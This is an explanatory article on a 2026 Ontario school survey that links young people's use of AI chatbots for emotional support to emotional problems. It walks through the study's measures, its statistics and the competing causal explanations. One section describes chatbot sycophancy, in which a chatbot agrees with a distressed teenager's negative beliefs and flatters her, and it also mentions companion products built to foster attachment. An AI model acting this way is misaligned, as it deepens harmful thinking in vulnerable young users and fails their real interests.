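# Young people's use of AI chatbots for emotional support and its link to emotional problems

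## What was reported, and the terms needed to understand it

AI chatbots are computer programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to write a fitting reply to almost any message. Many children and teenagers use chatbots for homework, and some also write to them about loneliness, quarrels with friends or worries at night. Researchers have begun to ask whether the young people who do this have worse mental health than others, and if so, why.

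On 31 August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics* published a study by Kamilla Bonnesen and Tracy Vaillancourt of the University of Ottawa and three colleagues. They analysed survey answers from 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario, Canada. About one in five had asked an AI chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. Of those students, 57.7% scored above a clinical threshold for emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the other students, according to the University of Ottawa's statement, *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. The university warned in the same statement that the study cannot show whether distress leads young people to use chatbots or chatbot use worsens their distress.

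Journalists mostly shortened the result to one phrase. CBC reported, in a story that appears in Longwoods' *As more teens turn to AI*, that students who turned to chatbots for emotional support were "twice as likely to have clinical emotional problems". Both "twice as likely" and "clinical emotional problems" are easy to misread.

A *clinical threshold* is a score above which a person has enough symptoms to call for further assessment. The students filled in a questionnaire at school and no doctor examined them, so a score above the threshold is not a diagnosis. The Danish newspaper story *Hver femte unge bruger AI til at håndtere følelsesmæssige problemer* (B.T., 2026), which draws on an interview with Bonnesen, describes the Ontario cut-off in much the same way, as identifying young people with so many symptoms of anxiety and depression that they may need further assessment or support.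 Nearly three in ten of the students who had not confided in a chatbot also scored above the threshold.

"Twice as likely" describes a *prevalence ratio*, the share of people with a problem in one group divided by the share in another. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* gives a ratio of 1.98, which is 57.7% divided by 29.2%. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Some studies instead report an *odds ratio*, which divides the number of people with a problem by the number without it in each group, then divides one result by the other. The same Ontario percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.3, so a prevalence ratio from one study and an odds ratio from another can differ even when the underlying percentages are the same.

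### Schoolwork and feelings

*Functional AI use* means using an AI chatbot for schoolwork and similar tasks. For example, a boy in grade 8 might ask ChatGPT why dividing three quarters by one eighth gives six, a bigger number than he started with. The chatbot might explain that he is working out how many eighths fit into three quarters.

*Affective AI use* means asking an AI chatbot for help with feelings or for advice about friends, family or other relationships. For example, later that evening the same boy finds out that two of his friends have started a group chat without him. He asks the same chatbot whether he did something wrong and whether he should bring it up tomorrow. The reply offers sympathy, some innocent explanations and a sentence he might open with, then asks how he is feeling now. He answers, and the conversation continues for half an hour.

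The fractions problem in the first conversation included everything needed to answer it. To advise him well about his friends in the second, someone would need to know them, or at least know him, but the chatbot has only his side of the story, written while he was upset. He also can't check the advice without acting on it.

The line between the two uses can blur. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, described both in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). He has chatbots write practice test questions, which is plainly functional. But before one of his first chemistry tests, he was so afraid of failing that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grades would survive. He was asking about school, but he wanted reassurance. A questionnaire has to count this as one use or the other, probably depending on how he reads the question.

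### Three kinds of chatbot

The boy in the example used one program for both purposes, so how someone uses a chatbot does not show what kind of product it is. A *general-purpose chatbot*, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is built for any kind of question. A *companion chatbot* is designed to act as a friend, partner or character. On Character.AI, for example, users chat with invented personalities. The Jed Foundation's *Why Your Teen Shouldn't Be Using AI Companions*, a guide from an American mental health charity, describes companions as tools made to feel emotionally supportive and to keep conversations going. A *purpose-built mental health chatbot* is one that its makers designed and tested to provide psychological support.

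The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) sorts these products differently, grouping Character.AI with ChatGPT. The charity's response to that advisory, *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, confirms that the advisory counts companions as general-purpose products. The psychologists were mainly concerned with whether a product was built with mental health in mind, and neither ChatGPT nor Character.AI was. But the grouping hides a difference that matters for teenagers, because a company that sells companionship has more reason to encourage attachment than one that sells a homework helper. A mental health label doesn't guarantee much either. Among apps made for emotional well-being, the association lists Woebot as one that experts developed from tested theories and Sonia as one of the less transparent ones.

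A finding about one kind of chatbot may not hold for another because the programs and their users differ. Woebot's makers say it follows rules, which in this type of program generally means that people wrote or approved the replies in advance. ChatGPT composes each reply during the conversation, and nobody checks it before the teenager reads it. Someone who installs a mental health app is looking for help, while a 12-year-old may start telling ChatGPT about a bad day because it was already open for homework.

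In *How do teens use AI?*, the American Academy of Pediatrics summarises a review of studies in which chatbots slightly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety among people aged 15 to 39. This does not necessarily contradict the Ontario result. The American Psychological Association noted in 2025 that the studies pointing to benefits did not include general-purpose chatbots, and that even products made for mental health lacked large, high-quality trials. If the studies in the review also left out general-purpose chatbots, they tested programs that few of the Ontario students may ever have used.

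It is unclear which programs those students used. The University of Ottawa's statement refers only to "an AI chatbot", so a student who once asked ChatGPT about a quarrel would seem to count the same as one who talks to a companion chatbot every night.

### Three explanations of the link

Even if young people who use chatbots for emotional support do have more emotional problems on average, that link doesn't show which causes the other. *Study finds highly distressed students use AI for mental health*, from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes a similar pattern: students with severe depression or severe anxiety were about twice as likely to use AI for their mental health. This wording makes distress sound like the cause, while the Ottawa wording makes chatbot use sound like the cause, but the order in which a link is described isn't evidence for either explanation.

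Distress may lead young people to use chatbots, rather than chatbot use causing distress. Researchers call this *reverse causation*, because the supposed effect is actually the cause. For example, a girl who has been low for months and does not want to burden her parents might start writing to a chatbot at night. She would have been over the clinical threshold even if chatbots did not exist. *When Kids Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, a blog post by the Canadian online-safety educators The White Hatter, compares this to a hospital waiting room, where people are sicker than in a coffee shop, but not because the waiting room made them ill.

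The educators' comparison can be taken further. Hospitals generally help their patients, yet those patients still look worse off than the customers in the coffee shop. Chatbots could likewise be helping distressed teenagers, and the Ontario percentages might look just as they do. Vaillancourt seems to lean towards distress coming first. Medimap's *One in Five Students Is Asking a Chatbot for Emotional Advice*, a second-hand account on a clinic-finding website, reports her view that a problem is usually already there and the chatbot is one more place to look for help.

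Another possibility is that chatbot use worsens distress. The mechanism that worries psychologists most is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Suppose the girl writes that all her friends secretly dislike her. A friend might tell her that this is not true, or ask what happened. A sycophantic chatbot accepts this and sympathises, and she goes to school the next day surer of it. The American Psychological Association describes this kind of cycle, in which a chatbot's agreement strengthens unhealthy thoughts. Bonnesen told B.T. that chatbots are very good at imitating empathy and telling users what they want to hear, and that some young people had already come to harm. Chatbot use may also worsen distress more slowly, by taking up time that young people would otherwise spend with other people.

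The remaining possibility is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both chatbot use and distress and can create a link between them even if neither affects the other. For example, a boy might be anxious because his classmates have shut him out. The exclusion also leaves him with no friend to ask for advice about a girl he likes, so he asks a chatbot. Exclusion leads to both his anxiety and his chatbot use, and neither causes the other. Age could also be a confounder. Older students in Ontario used chatbots for emotional support more often, and if they also have more symptoms for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that alone would create some link.

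All three explanations can be true of the same person. The excluded boy may grow more anxious, write to the chatbot more as a result, and then stop trying to make friends because the chatbot is easier company. The explanations can also hold for different people, with chatbots helping some and harming others, and an average over 40,000 students would combine these effects. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the Jed Foundation, told NPR that it is unclear from her own survey of students whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or students already in distress are more likely to turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said in the same story that, based on preliminary data, she thinks the link may run both ways, with struggling teenagers seeking out chatbots that then add to their troubles.

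### How researchers try to tell them apart

A *cross-sectional study*, such as the Ontario survey, measures everything at one time, so it cannot show which of two things came first. If a student reported that she had asked a chatbot about her feelings and that she was anxious, we cannot tell from her answers whether she was anxious before she sent the first message.

Researchers can analyze such data using *adjustment*, a statistical comparison of people who are alike on other measured factors. For example, they compare a lonely 15-year-old girl who confides in chatbots with an equally lonely 15-year-old girl who does not, and pool many such comparisons. The Ottawa researchers adjusted for demographic characteristics, loneliness, use of AI in schoolwork and *mattering*, the sense of being important to and valued by other people. After adjustment, the University of Ottawa reports, the prevalence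 of emotional problems was 26% higher among students who used chatbots for emotional support than among those who did not. Before adjustment, it was nearly twice as high. Adjustment accounts only for factors that researchers have measured, and measured well. If they do not ask whether a student's parents are separating, the separation remains a possible confounder. Adjustment also cannot show whether the chatbot use or the emotional problems came first.

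To find out whether chatbot use or symptoms came first, researchers need a *longitudinal study*, which measures the same people at two or more times. They might record students' symptoms and chatbot use in September and again in June. Among students with equal symptoms in September, they could then check whether those already confiding in a chatbot had worse symptoms by June than those who were not. They could also take students with equal chatbot use in September and check whether those with worse symptoms were using chatbots more by June. A confounder can still distort the results. For example, a break-up in August might lead a girl to start using a chatbot at once but worsen her symptoms only over the winter, which would make it look as if the chatbot had caused the decline.

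A *randomised trial* addresses that problem by assigning treatments at random. For example, researchers could toss a coin for each of 400 teenagers to decide whether they talk to a chatbot about their day for a month or keep a diary instead. Lonely and recently heartbroken teenagers would then be split roughly equally between the two groups, as would confounders that nobody measured, so a clear difference in mood at the end of the month would be hard to explain by anything except the chatbot. But researchers choose the product, the length of the trial and who may take part, and they could hardly ask a depressed 11-year-old to confide in an untested program for a year. A month-long trial of a purpose-built mental health chatbot would be rather weak evidence about how ChatGPT affects a teenager who has been writing to it every night since grade 7.

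## The Ontario school survey: how it was done and what it found

The Ontario figures come from the Ontario Health and Peer Relations Study, a broad survey in which students in several school boards answer online questions about their health, well-being and relationships with other young people. Vaillancourt leads the project with Daphne Korczak of the University of Toronto and the Hospital for Sick Children, according to the University of Ottawa. Other researchers use the survey for different purposes. In Brock University's *Bullying and Mental Health*, for example, a team plans to combine the answers of 12,721 students with regional figures on income inequality and violence.

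The AI study used survey answers collected between May 2025 and March 2026 from 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12, roughly ages 9 to 18. The White Hatter reports that their average age was about 13. The survey spanned parts of two school years, so the last students to answer had up to ten more months to try a chatbot than the first.

The students came from four of Ontario's 72 school boards. The university's statement does not explain how these four came to take part or what share of their students answered. If the boards were mostly urban, even 39,761 responses would mainly describe urban students. A school survey also tends to miss students who are often absent, including those who stay home because of anxiety.

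The surveys were anonymous, which probably made students more willing to admit confiding in a chatbot. But it also means that nobody can check an answer or ask a student what she meant by it. The university calls the wider project longitudinal, but the AI study used answers from only one point in time. Later rounds could show how chatbot use and symptoms change together if the researchers can match each student's answers across rounds.

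Bonnesen and Vaillancourt conceived the AI study, and Bonnesen led the statistical analysis and wrote up the results. Their co-authors were Amanda Krygsman, Sarah Hobson and Korczak. Medimap calls Vaillancourt the lead author, but Bonnesen's name comes first on the paper.

### The questions about chatbots

The public knows the survey's wording mainly from news reports. *Chatbots y salud mental* (2026), a story in the Argentine newspaper El Litoral, gives the fullest description of the question on affective AI use. The researchers asked students whether they had turned to a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about friends, parents or other people. B.T. describes the question in nearly the same words.

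The "or" in that question joins two rather different things. A 16-year-old who asks ChatGPT how to tell her father that she failed her driving test would answer yes, and so would a 12-year-old who tells it that he feels worthless. Only the boy is looking for what most people would call emotional support, while the girl wants advice. The combined answer doesn't show how many of the students who said yes wanted each kind of help, or whether the link with emotional problems comes mainly from those who wrote about their feelings.

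None of the descriptions mentions a time limit, so a student who asked for advice once, a year earlier, would presumably count. They also don't mention how often students did this, which chatbot they used, what they wrote about or whether they had talked to a person as well. The researchers may have asked about these things, since news reports usually leave out most of a questionnaire. They evidently recorded schoolwork use in more detail than yes or no, because they compared students who used AI for schoolwork to different degrees, and they may have done the same for affective use. But the published comparison is between students who had ever used AI in this way and students who had not.

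### Seven questions about anxiety and low mood

B.T. reports that the researchers measured emotional problems with seven questions from the Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales, which date from a large survey of Ontario families in 2014. The original checklist had 52 items on emotions, behaviour and attention. *The 2014 Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales (OCHS-EBS) Part I* reports that 19 child psychologists and psychiatrists selected these items by agreeing on how closely each one matched a symptom in the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders.

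Answering 52 items takes too long for many purposes, so the developers made a brief version. In her doctoral thesis, *Children's mental health need in Ontario*, Duncan (2019) reports that she and her colleagues chose its emotional items from 27 on depression and three forms of anxiety. Using parents' answers about more than 5,000 children, they estimated how well each item distinguished children with more emotional problems from those with fewer, and kept the best six. Four are about anxiety: being anxious or on edge, finding it hard to stop worrying, being too fearful, and being nervous or tense. The other two, having trouble enjoying oneself and feeling worthless, are closer to depression. The brief version later grew from 22 items to 25. The Ontario students answered seven emotional items, so the developers presumably added one to these six.

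In Duncan's version, each item scores 0 for "never or not true", 1 for "sometimes or somewhat true" and 2 for "often or very true", and the answers describe the past six months. Seven items scored this way give a total of 0 to 14, the range B.T. reports for the Ontario survey. Students who scored 7 or more were above the clinical threshold.

A student who answers "sometimes or somewhat true" to all seven items scores 7 and is above the threshold without having any symptom often. A student who often has three of the symptoms and never has the other four scores 6 and is below it. Crossing the threshold therefore depends at least as much on how many symptoms a student has as on how severe they are. It is also easier for students with anxiety than for those with only low mood. If the Ontario survey kept Duncan's six items, a student who often feels worthless and often can't enjoy anything, but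 has no anxiety, could not score above 6 even if the seventh item were also about low mood.

The published percentages imply that about 35% of all the students scored 7 or more. Parents in the 2014 survey reported much milder problems. Their average score on the six emotional items was 1.1 out of 12 for children aged 4 to 11 and 1.5 for those aged 12 to 17. These averages aren't directly comparable with the newer results, because the surveys were eleven years apart and differed by one item. The people answering were also different, and Duncan cites earlier research in which parents and adolescents often disagreed about the adolescents' problems. Testing the scale with parents therefore gives only partial evidence of how it works when students rate themselves.

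### How well the score agrees with an interview

The best evidence on self-ratings comes from Duncan, Wang and Boyle, in *Comparing the reliability and validity of youth‐reported checklists and standardized interviews*. They compared the brief checklist with a diagnostic interview in 325 young people in Ontario aged 12 to 18. They measured agreement with *kappa*, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 if the two methods agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The average kappa for emotional and behavioural problems was 0.586.

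Suppose, for example, that the checklist and the interview each identify 35 out of 100 teenagers as having a problem. They would agree on about 55 of the 100 by chance alone, and on about 81 with a kappa of 0.586. Of the 35 teenagers above the checklist's threshold, the interview would confirm about 26 and reject 9, and it would find another 9 that the checklist had missed. Because the totals would match, the checklist could give a fair estimate of how common emotional problems are in a large group, even though it would be wrong fairly often about individual teenagers.

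The researchers also calculated a corrected kappa of 0.841. People give slightly different answers when they repeat the same checklist or interview, which limits how well any two methods can agree, and the corrected figure estimates the agreement without that inconsistency. This higher figure is good evidence that the checklist and the interview measure much the same thing. But the Ontario students' questionnaire answers had the same kind of inconsistency, so the uncorrected figure is the better guide to how often the questionnaire would classify them as an interview would.

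Parents' answers agreed with interviews better than young people's did. Boyle, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *The 25-Item Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales-Brief Version*, found a kappa of 0.721 for emotional disorder in a sample of 452. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from averaging, because the 0.586 for young people combines emotional and behavioural problems. The figure for emotional problems alone could be higher or lower.

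In both studies, interviewers without clinical training read out standard questions. For the parent interviews in the 2014 survey, Duncan explains, the interviewers learned to read each question as worded, encourage yes-or-no answers and avoid probing. A psychiatrist would ask follow-up questions and might decide, for example, that a boy's worries were a reasonable response to his mother's illness. Good agreement between a checklist and this kind of interview shows that the checklist can be used in place of the more expensive interview, but not that a psychiatrist would diagnose the same children.

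All of this is least certain for the youngest students. Grade 4 students are usually 9 or 10, but the young people who rated themselves in the test by Duncan and colleagues were at least 12. The 2014 survey included younger children, but Statistics Canada told families it would question parents, teachers and young people aged 12 to 17. *Validating the Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales-Brief Version (OCHS-EBS-B)* (2024) covers children as young as 2 with a chronic physical illness, but parents answered for them. So none of these studies tested whether 9-year-olds can describe their own feelings on this scale or, if they can, whether 7 is the right threshold for them.

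A 9-year-old might take "on edge" literally, or find it hard to think back over six months. If such errors are about equally common among children who confide in chatbots and children who don't, they will usually make the link look weaker than it is. Medical Dialogues reports that the link did not differ significantly by school level, which is mildly reassuring. But elementary school in Ontario normally runs to grade 8. If the researchers divided the students that way, the younger group included many 12- and 13-year-olds, and we can learn little about grade 4 from the result.

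### How many students confided in chatbots

Of the 39,761 students, 8,408 (21.1%) reported affective AI use. About twice as many (43.2%) had used AI for schoolwork. Students who used it heavily for schoolwork were more likely to talk to it about their personal problems.

According to Medimap, the rate of affective use was 34.2% among gender-diverse students (those who do not describe themselves simply as a boy or a girl), 27.2% among girls and 14.2% among boys. The rate for girls was nearly twice that for boys. Gender-diverse students were probably a small group, since the overall rate of 21.1% is close to what an equal mix of girls and boys would give. Affective use was also more common among older students than younger ones, and among racialized students than white students.

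### The link with emotional problems

Students who had confided in a chatbot scored above the clinical threshold about twice as often (57.7% against 29.2%). They also had higher emotional problem scores overall, felt lonelier and had a weaker sense of mattering.

The prevalence ratio of 1.98 has a 95% *confidence interval* of 1.91 to 2.04, Medical Dialogues reports. If researchers repeated the survey many times with new students and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. This interval is narrow because the sample is so large, and chance is not a believable explanation for a difference this large. But the interval accounts only for chance. A confusing question or an unusual choice of school boards could change the ratio by more than a few hundredths, and surveying more students from the same boards with the same questionnaire wouldn't correct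 the error.

The researchers had to account for similarities among students at the same school. These students share teachers, a neighbourhood and often friends, so their answers tend to be more alike than those of students picked at random across the province. If every student at a school gave identical answers, a survey of 400 students at each of 100 schools would produce 40,000 questionnaires but only 100 separate pieces of information. Real schools are far less uniform than that, but treating each student's answers as independent would still make the results look more precise than they are.

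Statistical models can account for similarities among schoolmates by giving each school its own starting level of emotional problems or by widening the margin of error. The University of Ottawa says the models accounted for schools but doesn't say how. The adjustment seems to have made little difference to the main result. A rough calculation from the published percentages, treating all the students as unrelated, gives an interval of about 1.93 to 2.03, only slightly narrower than the published one.

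Missing answers were another problem. Suppose a girl answers six of the seven emotional items but skips the one about feeling worthless. If the researchers drop her from the analysis, they lose all her other answers. If they score the skipped item as 0, they may wrongly place her below the threshold. If many students skip that item because it is painful, either choice would understate emotional problems in the whole sample.

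A common solution is *multiple imputation*, in which a computer program fills the gap with a plausible value, perhaps a 1, based on students whose other answers resemble the girl's. The program does this many times, producing copies of the data with somewhat different values in the gaps. Researchers analyse every copy and combine the results, and the more the copies differ, the larger the margin of error. The university did not specify in its statement whether the team used this method. Such methods rely on a student's other answers to give a good idea of the missing one, so they work badly if the girl skipped the item because she feels worthless and nothing else in her answers hints at it.

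The 26% difference that remained after adjustment for demographics, loneliness, mattering and functional AI use is a relative difference (a prevalence ratio of 1.26), not 26 percentage points. If 30 out of 100 students without affective use were above the threshold, about 38 out of 100 otherwise similar students with affective use would be.

The fall from 1.98 to 1.26 is the combined effect of all the adjustments. The university's statement gives no intermediate results, so readers can't tell whether most of the fall is due to loneliness or to something else, such as gender, since girls use chatbots this way more often and may also report more anxiety. The statement also doesn't name the questionnaires that the researchers used to measure loneliness and mattering.

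Functional AI use was also linked to emotional problems, though more weakly. Medical Dialogues describes a moderate *dose-response relationship*, meaning that emotional problems were more common the more students used AI for schoolwork, and The White Hatter calls the association modest. Medical Dialogues reports the graded link from models that included both kinds of use, so it wasn't due only to heavy schoolwork users being more likely to confide in chatbots. Among students with the same answer on affective use, those who relied on AI more for schoolwork still tended to have somewhat more emotional problems.

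### Who uses chatbots more, and in whom the link is stronger

Some news reports confuse two of the study's results. One is which students are more likely to confide in a chatbot. The other is how much more common emotional problems are among students who confide in one than among those who don't, and whether that difference is larger in some groups. A group can have a high rate of use but only a weak link between use and emotional problems.

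An example with invented numbers shows this. Suppose half of the boys who confide in chatbots are above the threshold, compared with a quarter of the other boys. The prevalence ratio for boys is then 2. If 75% of the gender-diverse students who confide in chatbots are above the threshold, compared with 60% of the other gender-diverse students, their ratio is only 1.25, even though they have more emotional problems than boys whether or not they confide in chatbots. The ratio would still be 1.25 if they confided in chatbots far more often than boys.

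Medical Dialogues reports that girls, gender-diverse students, and Black, Indigenous and other minority students were more likely to use AI for emotional purposes. It also reports that the link between this use and emotional problems was weaker among gender-diverse students than among boys. The Taiwanese health reporter 林 (2026), in *把AI當「心事顧問」*, instead wrote that the link was more pronounced in all of these groups. 林 was working from stories in the *New York Post* and *The Washington Post*, and the two results could have been mixed up at any stage. The mistake would lead readers to think that chatbot use goes along with the greatest extra distress in gender-diverse students.

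Medical Dialogues reports this in a muddled sentence that appears to describe a link between chatbot use and gender identity. But its next sentence reports no significant *interaction* (a link that differs between groups) for school level. The sentence on gender therefore most likely means that the researchers found an interaction for gender.

The link might be weaker among gender-diverse students partly because the ratio has less room to rise when many of those who never confide in a chatbot are already above the threshold. If 60% of them are, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, even if every student who does confide is above it. Whether this happened in Ontario depends on the share of students above the threshold in each gender group, which neither the university nor Medical Dialogues gives. Medical Dialogues reports higher rates of use among girls and racialized students, but not whether the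 link is stronger or weaker for them.

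## What the Ontario numbers can and cannot show

The published percentages are enough to rebuild the table behind the main result to within about 20 students. Of the 8,408 students who reported affective AI use, 57.7% (about 4,850) scored above the clinical threshold, compared with 29.2% (about 9,155) of the other 31,353.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective AI use | 4,850 | 3,558 | 8,408 |
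| No affective AI use | 9,155 | 22,198 | 31,353 |
| All students | 14,005 | 25,756 | 39,761 |

Comparing the rows gives the familiar ratio of 1.98. Comparing the columns gives a ratio of 2.5, because about 35% of the students above the threshold had confided in a chatbot, against 14% of those below it. So a journalist could use the same data to report that students who confide in chatbots are twice as likely to have emotional problems, or that students with emotional problems are two and a half times as likely to confide in chatbots.

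About two thirds of the 14,000 students above the threshold had not confided in a chatbot. Even if chatbots caused the entire difference between the two rows, 29% of students would still have been above the threshold had none of them ever confided in one.

### Is chatbot use a useful warning sign?

The researchers describe affective AI use as a potential marker of distress, according to The White Hatter. A marker doesn't have to cause the problem it indicates. Tobacco-stained fingers, for example, are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both. Affective use could therefore be a good marker whichever explanation of the link is right, and the table is enough to check how good a marker it is.

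If a school asked all its students the survey's question and followed up everyone who said yes, it would miss about 65% of the students above the threshold and follow up about 14% of those below it. Of the students followed up, 58% would be above the threshold, compared with 35% of students in general.

In a class of 30, about six students would say yes. Three or four of them would be above the threshold, but so would about seven of the 24 who said no. A teacher who spoke only to the six would miss most of the students with many symptoms. A yes usefully raises the chance that a student is above the threshold from 35% to 58%, but a no lowers it only to 29%, which is too little to be reassuring.

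Even the 58% is based on questionnaire scores. Suppose the questionnaire agrees with diagnostic interviews about as well as it did in the earlier test on 12- to 18-year-olds, and interviews would also identify problems in 35% of students overall. Interviews would then confirm a problem in only about half of the students the questionnaire flagged.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the school does when a student says yes. In the University of Ottawa's statement, Vaillancourt recommends an open, nonjudgmental conversation. A false alarm would then lead to a few minutes' talk with an adult, which the student might welcome anyway. If the school instead sent every student who said yes to a counsellor with a waiting list, 42% of the places would go to students below the threshold. Students would also soon learn what a yes leads to, and some would start saying no. Answers to the anonymous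 survey had no such consequences, so its figures are probably better than a school could expect. A school that wants to find anxious students can ask about anxiety directly, which takes seven questions.

Clinicians can ask about chatbot use to learn what part it plays in a patient's life. *Quel rôle jouent les robots conversationnels dans votre santé mentale?* (St-Cyr-Leroux, 2026) describes AWARE, a framework from a Canadian team led by Alexandre Hudon of the University of Montreal. It is meant to help mental health professionals ask patients systematically about AI, much as they already ask about sleep and alcohol. The error rates above hardly matter for this purpose, because these patients have already come for help and the question doesn't need to detect distress.

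### What remains after adjustment

Medical Dialogues makes the stronger claim that affective use is a "distinct indicator" of distress regardless of loneliness or mattering. If so, a teacher who already knew how lonely a student was would still learn something about the student's distress from hearing that they used a chatbot for emotional support. The evidence for this claim is the adjusted ratio of 1.26.

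The fall from a 98% excess to a 26% excess looks as if three quarters of the difference disappeared, but the two percentages have different bases. If 57.7% of the chatbot users were above the threshold, and that is 26% more than among similar students who had not used chatbots this way, then about 46% of those similar students were above it. So the adjusted comparison is roughly 58% against 46%, where the unadjusted one was 58% against 29%. Of the original gap of 28.5 percentage points, about 16.5 went with the measured factors and 12 remained. (This assumes that the ratio is the same for every kind of student, which is not quite true, since it seems to be lower among gender-diverse students.)

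Some of what remained may be loneliness that the questionnaire missed. In an invented example, a school has 1,000 lonely students and 1,000 others, and chatbots have no effect on any of them. Of the lonely students, 35% confide in chatbots and 60% are above the threshold. Of the others, 10% confide in chatbots and 15% are above it. Without adjustment, the chatbot users have a prevalence ratio of 1.48, entirely because more of them are lonely. Adjusting for true loneliness would bring the ratio down to 1. But if the questionnaire puts one student in five in the wrong group, adjustment brings it down only to about 1.3. Affective use would then look like a distinct indicator only because the questionnaire measured loneliness imperfectly.

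Adjusting for mattering may create the opposite problem, making the remaining ratio too small. Feeling worthless is one of the items on the brief emotional scale, and a student who feels worthless will probably also report that she doesn't matter to other people. Adjusting for mattering may therefore partly mean adjusting for the emotional problems themselves.

### Is loneliness a cause or a result?

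Whether 1.26 is a better estimate than 1.98 depends on how the students became lonely and what shaped their sense of mattering, which a survey taken at one time can't show.

Loneliness could cause chatbot use, as it might for a boy whose classmates have shut him out. In that case, loneliness is a confounder, and the researchers were right to compare him with equally lonely students. If everyone were like him, and there were no other confounders or reverse causation, 1.26 would be the effect of chatbot use. About 1,000 of the 4,850 chatbot users above the threshold would then be above it because they used chatbots.

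Chatbot use could also cause distress by making students lonely. For example, a girl with several friends starts talking to a chatbot every evening. She answers her friends' messages less often, they stop inviting her, and by spring she is lonely and miserable. Comparing her with an equally lonely girl who never used a chatbot would hide the harm it did, a mistake called *overadjustment*. If chatbots harmed students only by making them lonely, a perfect adjustment for loneliness would give a ratio of 1 despite the harm. The unadjusted ratio would be nearer the truth, and as many as 2,400 of the users above the threshold might be there because of chatbots. Overadjustment would also hide a benefit if talking to a chatbot made some students less lonely and therefore less sad.

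Or chatbot use and distress could each cause loneliness. In an invented example of 1,000 students, 200 confide in chatbots, and 30% are distressed whether or not they do. Loneliness affects 10% of students with neither chatbot use nor distress, 40% of those with only chatbot use, 50% of those with only distress and 80% of those with both. Among the lonely students, 46% of the chatbot users are distressed, compared with 68% of the others. This is because the lonely students who don't use chatbots must be lonely for some other reason, which is often distress. Among students who are not lonely, chatbot users are also less often distressed (12.5% against 19%). Adjusting for loneliness would therefore make chatbot use look protective when it has no effect on distress.

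If chatbots relieved loneliness while distress increased it, adjusting for loneliness would bias the ratio in the opposite direction. A chatbot user who was as lonely as a classmate who didn't use one would probably be more distressed, so the adjustment would make chatbot use look harmful even if it had no link to distress.

An Ontario classroom could easily contain students of all these kinds, so the effect of chatbots could be larger or smaller than 1.26. A ratio adjusted for gender, age and ethnicity alone would help, because chatbots don't change any of these. Measuring loneliness before students start using chatbots would help more, but this requires a study that follows them over time.

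### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

The *E-value* is a way to judge how easily an unmeasured confounder could explain a link. It is the smallest ratio by which the confounder would have to be associated with both chatbot use and emotional problems, beyond the factors already in the analysis, to account for the whole link. For a ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

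For the adjusted ratio, this gives 1.26 + √(1.26 × 0.26), or about 1.8. For the unadjusted ratio, it gives 1.98 + √(1.98 × 0.98), or about 3.4. A confounder could just about explain the adjusted link if it were 1.8 times as common among chatbot users as among other students and made emotional problems 1.8 times as common. Both figures would have to be 3.4 to explain the unadjusted link.

An E-value of 1.8 is not high, but it is the minimum strength a confounder would need to explain the whole link. A confounder of that strength would be enough only if nearly all chatbot users had it, and a less common one would have to be stronger.

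Earlier mental illness could explain part of the Ontario excess. AJMC (2026) reports that in a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 by the research institute RAND, those who had already spoken with a doctor about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for it. If the same odds ratio held in Ontario, and 20% of the students who had not confided in a chatbot had a history of mental illness, about 32% of those who had confided in one would have such a history. If that history made a student 2.5 times as likely to be above the threshold now, it would by itself produce a ratio of about 1.14 between chatbot users and other students. Accounting for it would reduce the excess from 26% to about 11%.

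Earlier illness alone probably wouldn't explain the adjusted link, but two unrelated factors with effects of that size together would. But students with a history of illness are often lonely too, so adjusting for loneliness has already removed part of that history's influence.

Several other factors could contribute:

- **Bullying.** Young people who reported being bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be among the heaviest emotional users of AI in a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. Those heavy users were only 9% of the young people using AI, so the link with ever having asked a chatbot for advice is probably weaker.
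- **Family conflict.** The Ontario question covered advice about parents. A student whose parents fight with him has more to ask about, as well as more reason to be anxious. In the same American survey, young people with little family or community support were also more likely to rely on AI for emotional or social support.
- **Poor sleep.** A student lying awake at two in the morning is likely to feel worse the next day, and a chatbot is one of the few things that will answer her at that hour. But late conversations may also be what keeps her awake, so adjusting for sleep would raise the same difficulty as adjusting for loneliness.
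- **Total screen time.** Students who are always on their phones have more chances to try a chatbot. The adjustment for AI use in schoolwork may capture a little of this.

None of these appears among the factors that the University of Ottawa and Medical Dialogues list. The university's list begins with "things like", so the researchers may have adjusted for more. A team at Brock University is using the wider survey for a project on bullying and mental health, so the survey probably asked about bullying, but the AI study may not have adjusted for the answers.

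Adjusting for the factors the researchers included cut the ratio from 1.98 to 1.26, dividing it by 1.57. The factors they left out would only have to divide it by a further 1.26 to bring it to 1, meaning no link. I would not be surprised if they did, though nobody can know without measuring them.

### Problems that adjustment does not solve

Adjusting for every confounder would still not rule out reverse causation, in which distress leads students to use chatbots. For distress to account for the whole unadjusted link, students above the threshold would have to be about 2.5 times as likely as others to ask a chatbot for support. That would not be surprising for something people use when they feel bad. According to Horváth (2026), in *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben*, the researchers suspect that children who are already struggling turn to chatbots, but they cannot prove causation in either direction.

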